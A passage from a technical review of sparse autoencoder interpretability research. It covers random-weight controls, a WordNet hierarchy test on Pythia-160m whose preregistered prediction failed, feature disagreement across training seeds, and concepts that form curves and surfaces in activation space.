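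The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. An atom can consist of 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned perpendicular direction and still satisfy the constraint. It can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any atom being able to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but a partial match can still be useful. When they raised the required cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, which limits the perpendicular component to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 and probing to 0.637, while RAVEL fell only to 0.681.

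The good probing score of the version with a frozen decoder is also unsurprising. Its encoder could learn freely, and probing does not depend on the decoder's atoms, as Chanin showed by shuffling the decoder.

A random encoder is a better control for probing, and the two groups' results with it are close. With five latents, an SAE with random weights scored 0.744 in Chanin's audit, compared with 0.858 for the trained one. In the other group's test, the frozen encoder scored 0.731, compared with 0.849 for the trained one. Training adds about 0.12, but an SAE can get most of its score above the 0.50 expected from guessing without learning when latents should fire. This is possibly because almost any concept will correlate with a few of the tens of thousands of random latents.

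RAVEL seems to be a poor test outside layer 12 of Gemma. In one Llama configuration, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. A small gap on RAVEL therefore doesn't mean that two SAEs are about equally good.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to these experiments. Chanin cites them as complementary to the audit, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

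Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they found that SAEs trained on models with random weights had latents about as easy to describe as those from trained models. The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, makes the more limited claim that this happens in many settings across a range of Pythia models. A random model still gives different activations to different tokens, so an SAE can find describable patterns in those activations. The model didn't learn these patterns, so a good description score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned features.

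### A synthetic formula tested on Pythia-160m

Zhang and colleagues tried to test their synthetic threshold on Pythia-160m, a small language model. The threshold is the penalty above which one parent atom gives a lower loss than separate child atoms, and it rises as the children differ more. They used public TopK SAEs trained on the model and families of words from WordNet, such as a general noun and the more specific nouns under it.

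For each family, they estimated the threshold from the model's activations. They then measured how closely the parent's direction matched the SAE's atoms and subtracted the average match for the children. A higher threshold favors separate child atoms, so the theory predicts a negative correlation between the threshold and this gap.

They developed the measurement on 50 families, fixed it, and applied it to new ones. The correlations below are between ranks and adjust for the number of children:

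| Layer | Direction used for the parent | Development families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Average of the family's activations | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | Direction in which the family varies most | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

As a control, they replaced each family's children with children from other families and recomputed the correlation 500 times. No shuffle produced a correlation as strong as either real one (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws). However, when they used the average direction at layer 11, the correlation fell within the shuffled range (p = 0.108). The finding therefore depends on choosing a different direction for each layer.

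Zhang and colleagues developed the gap only after their preregistered test failed. That test measured how often a family's words shared the same strongest latent, and they had said in advance that the theory would pass only if this measure's correlation with the threshold was −0.6 or lower. It was +0.41. The correlation was also positive at a different site in Pythia-160m (+0.12) and in the larger Pythia-410m (+0.49). Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to family size, since one latent is more likely to be the strongest for every word in a small family by chance.

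They report all this openly, and testing the new measure on unseen families guards against overfitting to the development data. But the held-out test can't show that the gap measures what the theory describes. The estimated threshold and the gap both use directions from the same activations. If a family's members differ a lot, their shared direction may match individual atoms less well in almost any dictionary, even without a tradeoff between parent and child atoms. The controls for the correlation randomize the families but not the SAE, so they don't rule this out. An SAE with random atoms would be a useful comparison.

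An experiment that changed the model's activations also failed to separate parent from child. Adding a family's parent direction at layer 6 made words for the parent category more likely, but adding the child direction had exactly the same median effect. Random directions had almost no effect, which shows that the model uses something in the family's shared subspace.

The result is modest evidence that SAE atoms reflect family structure in activations. It comes from one small model and one set of SAEs, which fix the number of active latents instead of using the penalty in the formula. It also provides little evidence about gaps in the firing of a parent's latent.

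### What disagreement between seeds means

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds should match closely if each has one latent for every true feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained this way often don't match. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. The mismatch appeared in three language models and several SAE architectures.

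This is strong evidence that neither SAE has found a complete list of the model's features, but weaker evidence that the individual latents are wrong. If the model had about 440,000 equally useful features and each SAE learned a random 131,000 of them perfectly, the two would also share about 30%. Real features differ in how much they reduce the error, so two good SAEs should learn many of the same ones. Still, the example shows that a narrow SAE can be unstable without being inaccurate. Song and colleagues found that the same is true of a wide SAE with surplus latents.

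Agreement between seeds doesn't prove recovery. In a strict hierarchy, the loss favors merging the parent into the child, so every seed may produce the same merged atom. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. But on the small synthetic dataset that Song and colleagues used, TopK SAEs did much better than standard ones. Either the synthetic ranking doesn't carry over to language models, or L1 SAEs learn the same wrong features across seeds.

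Some of the disagreement may come from too little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, although reconstruction and probing scores were already close to their final values at 5 million. More data didn't consistently reduce absorption.

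Reproducibility scores need a baseline, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each one with the score random dictionaries would get. In runs with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged even though the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the random value.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines features that fail to reappear across training runs, defining a feature's stability as the probability that an independently trained SAE contains one with a similar direction. Although the unstable features did not reappear individually, groups of them spanned low-dimensional subspaces that did. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the unstable features also carry little information for reconstruction or prediction. These findings suggest that different runs often describe the same part of the activation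 space with different atoms.

A reproducible subspace doesn't imply that an SAE has recovered the true features. In the two-feature case, the true dictionary, {p, c}, and the merged one, {p, (p + c)/√2}, span the same plane. An SAE could find that plane from every seed and still have an "animal" latent that doesn't fire on dogs. The result is reassuring about the information SAEs preserve, but it doesn't show that a single latent represents a single feature.

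### Features that form curves and surfaces

Features may also be unstable because some concepts are not single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined concepts that vary continuously in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week formed a loop, and colors formed a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving an activation gradually from the center of the "Wednesday" examples to the center of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

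A circle shows how this leads seeds to disagree. Four atoms spaced 90 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on it exactly, with at most two latents active at once. Rotating all four atoms by 45 degrees gives an equally valid dictionary, but each new atom has a cosine of only 0.71 with its closest match in the old one.

Bhalla and colleagues describe two good ways for an SAE to represent such a shape. A small group of latents can fire together and span the whole shape, which they call capture, or each latent can cover one region of it, which they call tiling. The SAEs they studied often mixed the two, with many redundant latents covering a shape in fragments. In their synthetic test, which used known shapes in 128 dimensions and SAEs with 512 latents, capture was best with about four active latents. This resembles the finding for ordinary features that L0 can be too low or too high.

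They could still recover the shapes in that test by looking for groups of latents that tended to fire together or exclude one another. They warn that this is less reliable when latents respond to a mixture of things, as they often do in language models.

SynthSAEBench is too easy in one respect, because it contains only straight directions. It also gives every feature one correct atom, whereas a curved feature has many equally good sets of atoms and no obvious MCC. We don't know how much this matters overall. Bhalla and colleagues showed that curved features exist, but they chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote sentences in which little else changed, so we can't infer from their results how common these features are.

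### Unknown numbers of features and unknown correlations

A test gets harder with more features, because they overlap more in the same space and because an SAE hedges more when there are more features per latent. SynthSAEBench-16k matches the estimated overlap for a billion features in Gemma-2-2B, but it has only four features per latent. If Gemma has a billion features, an SAE with 65,536 latents has one latent for roughly every 15,000 features, and the benchmark is too easy as a test of hedging. If Gemma has only four features per latent, or about 262,000 in total, random directions would overlap less than in the benchmark (about 0.10 instead of 0.15, by a rough calculation), so the benchmark's superposition noise would be too severe. Many of a billion features would also be extremely rare, so their number alone doesn't determine how much harm they would do.

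The standard synthetic model could also overstate or understate the problems that correlation causes in language models. It understates them if strongly correlated pairs like "rain" and "umbrella" are common, or if features that occur together also have similar directions.

The hierarchies in the synthetic data may be too strict. In a language model, the "dog" feature might sometimes be active when the "animal" feature is not, for instance in "hot dog", and even occasional exceptions like this would limit absorption.

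Researchers could make the generators more realistic if they could measure these correlations, but absorption distorts the obvious measure, which is how often an SAE's latents fire together. In the two-feature case, the "animal" and "dog" latents never fire together, so the strongest possible positive dependence between two features would look like mutual exclusion.
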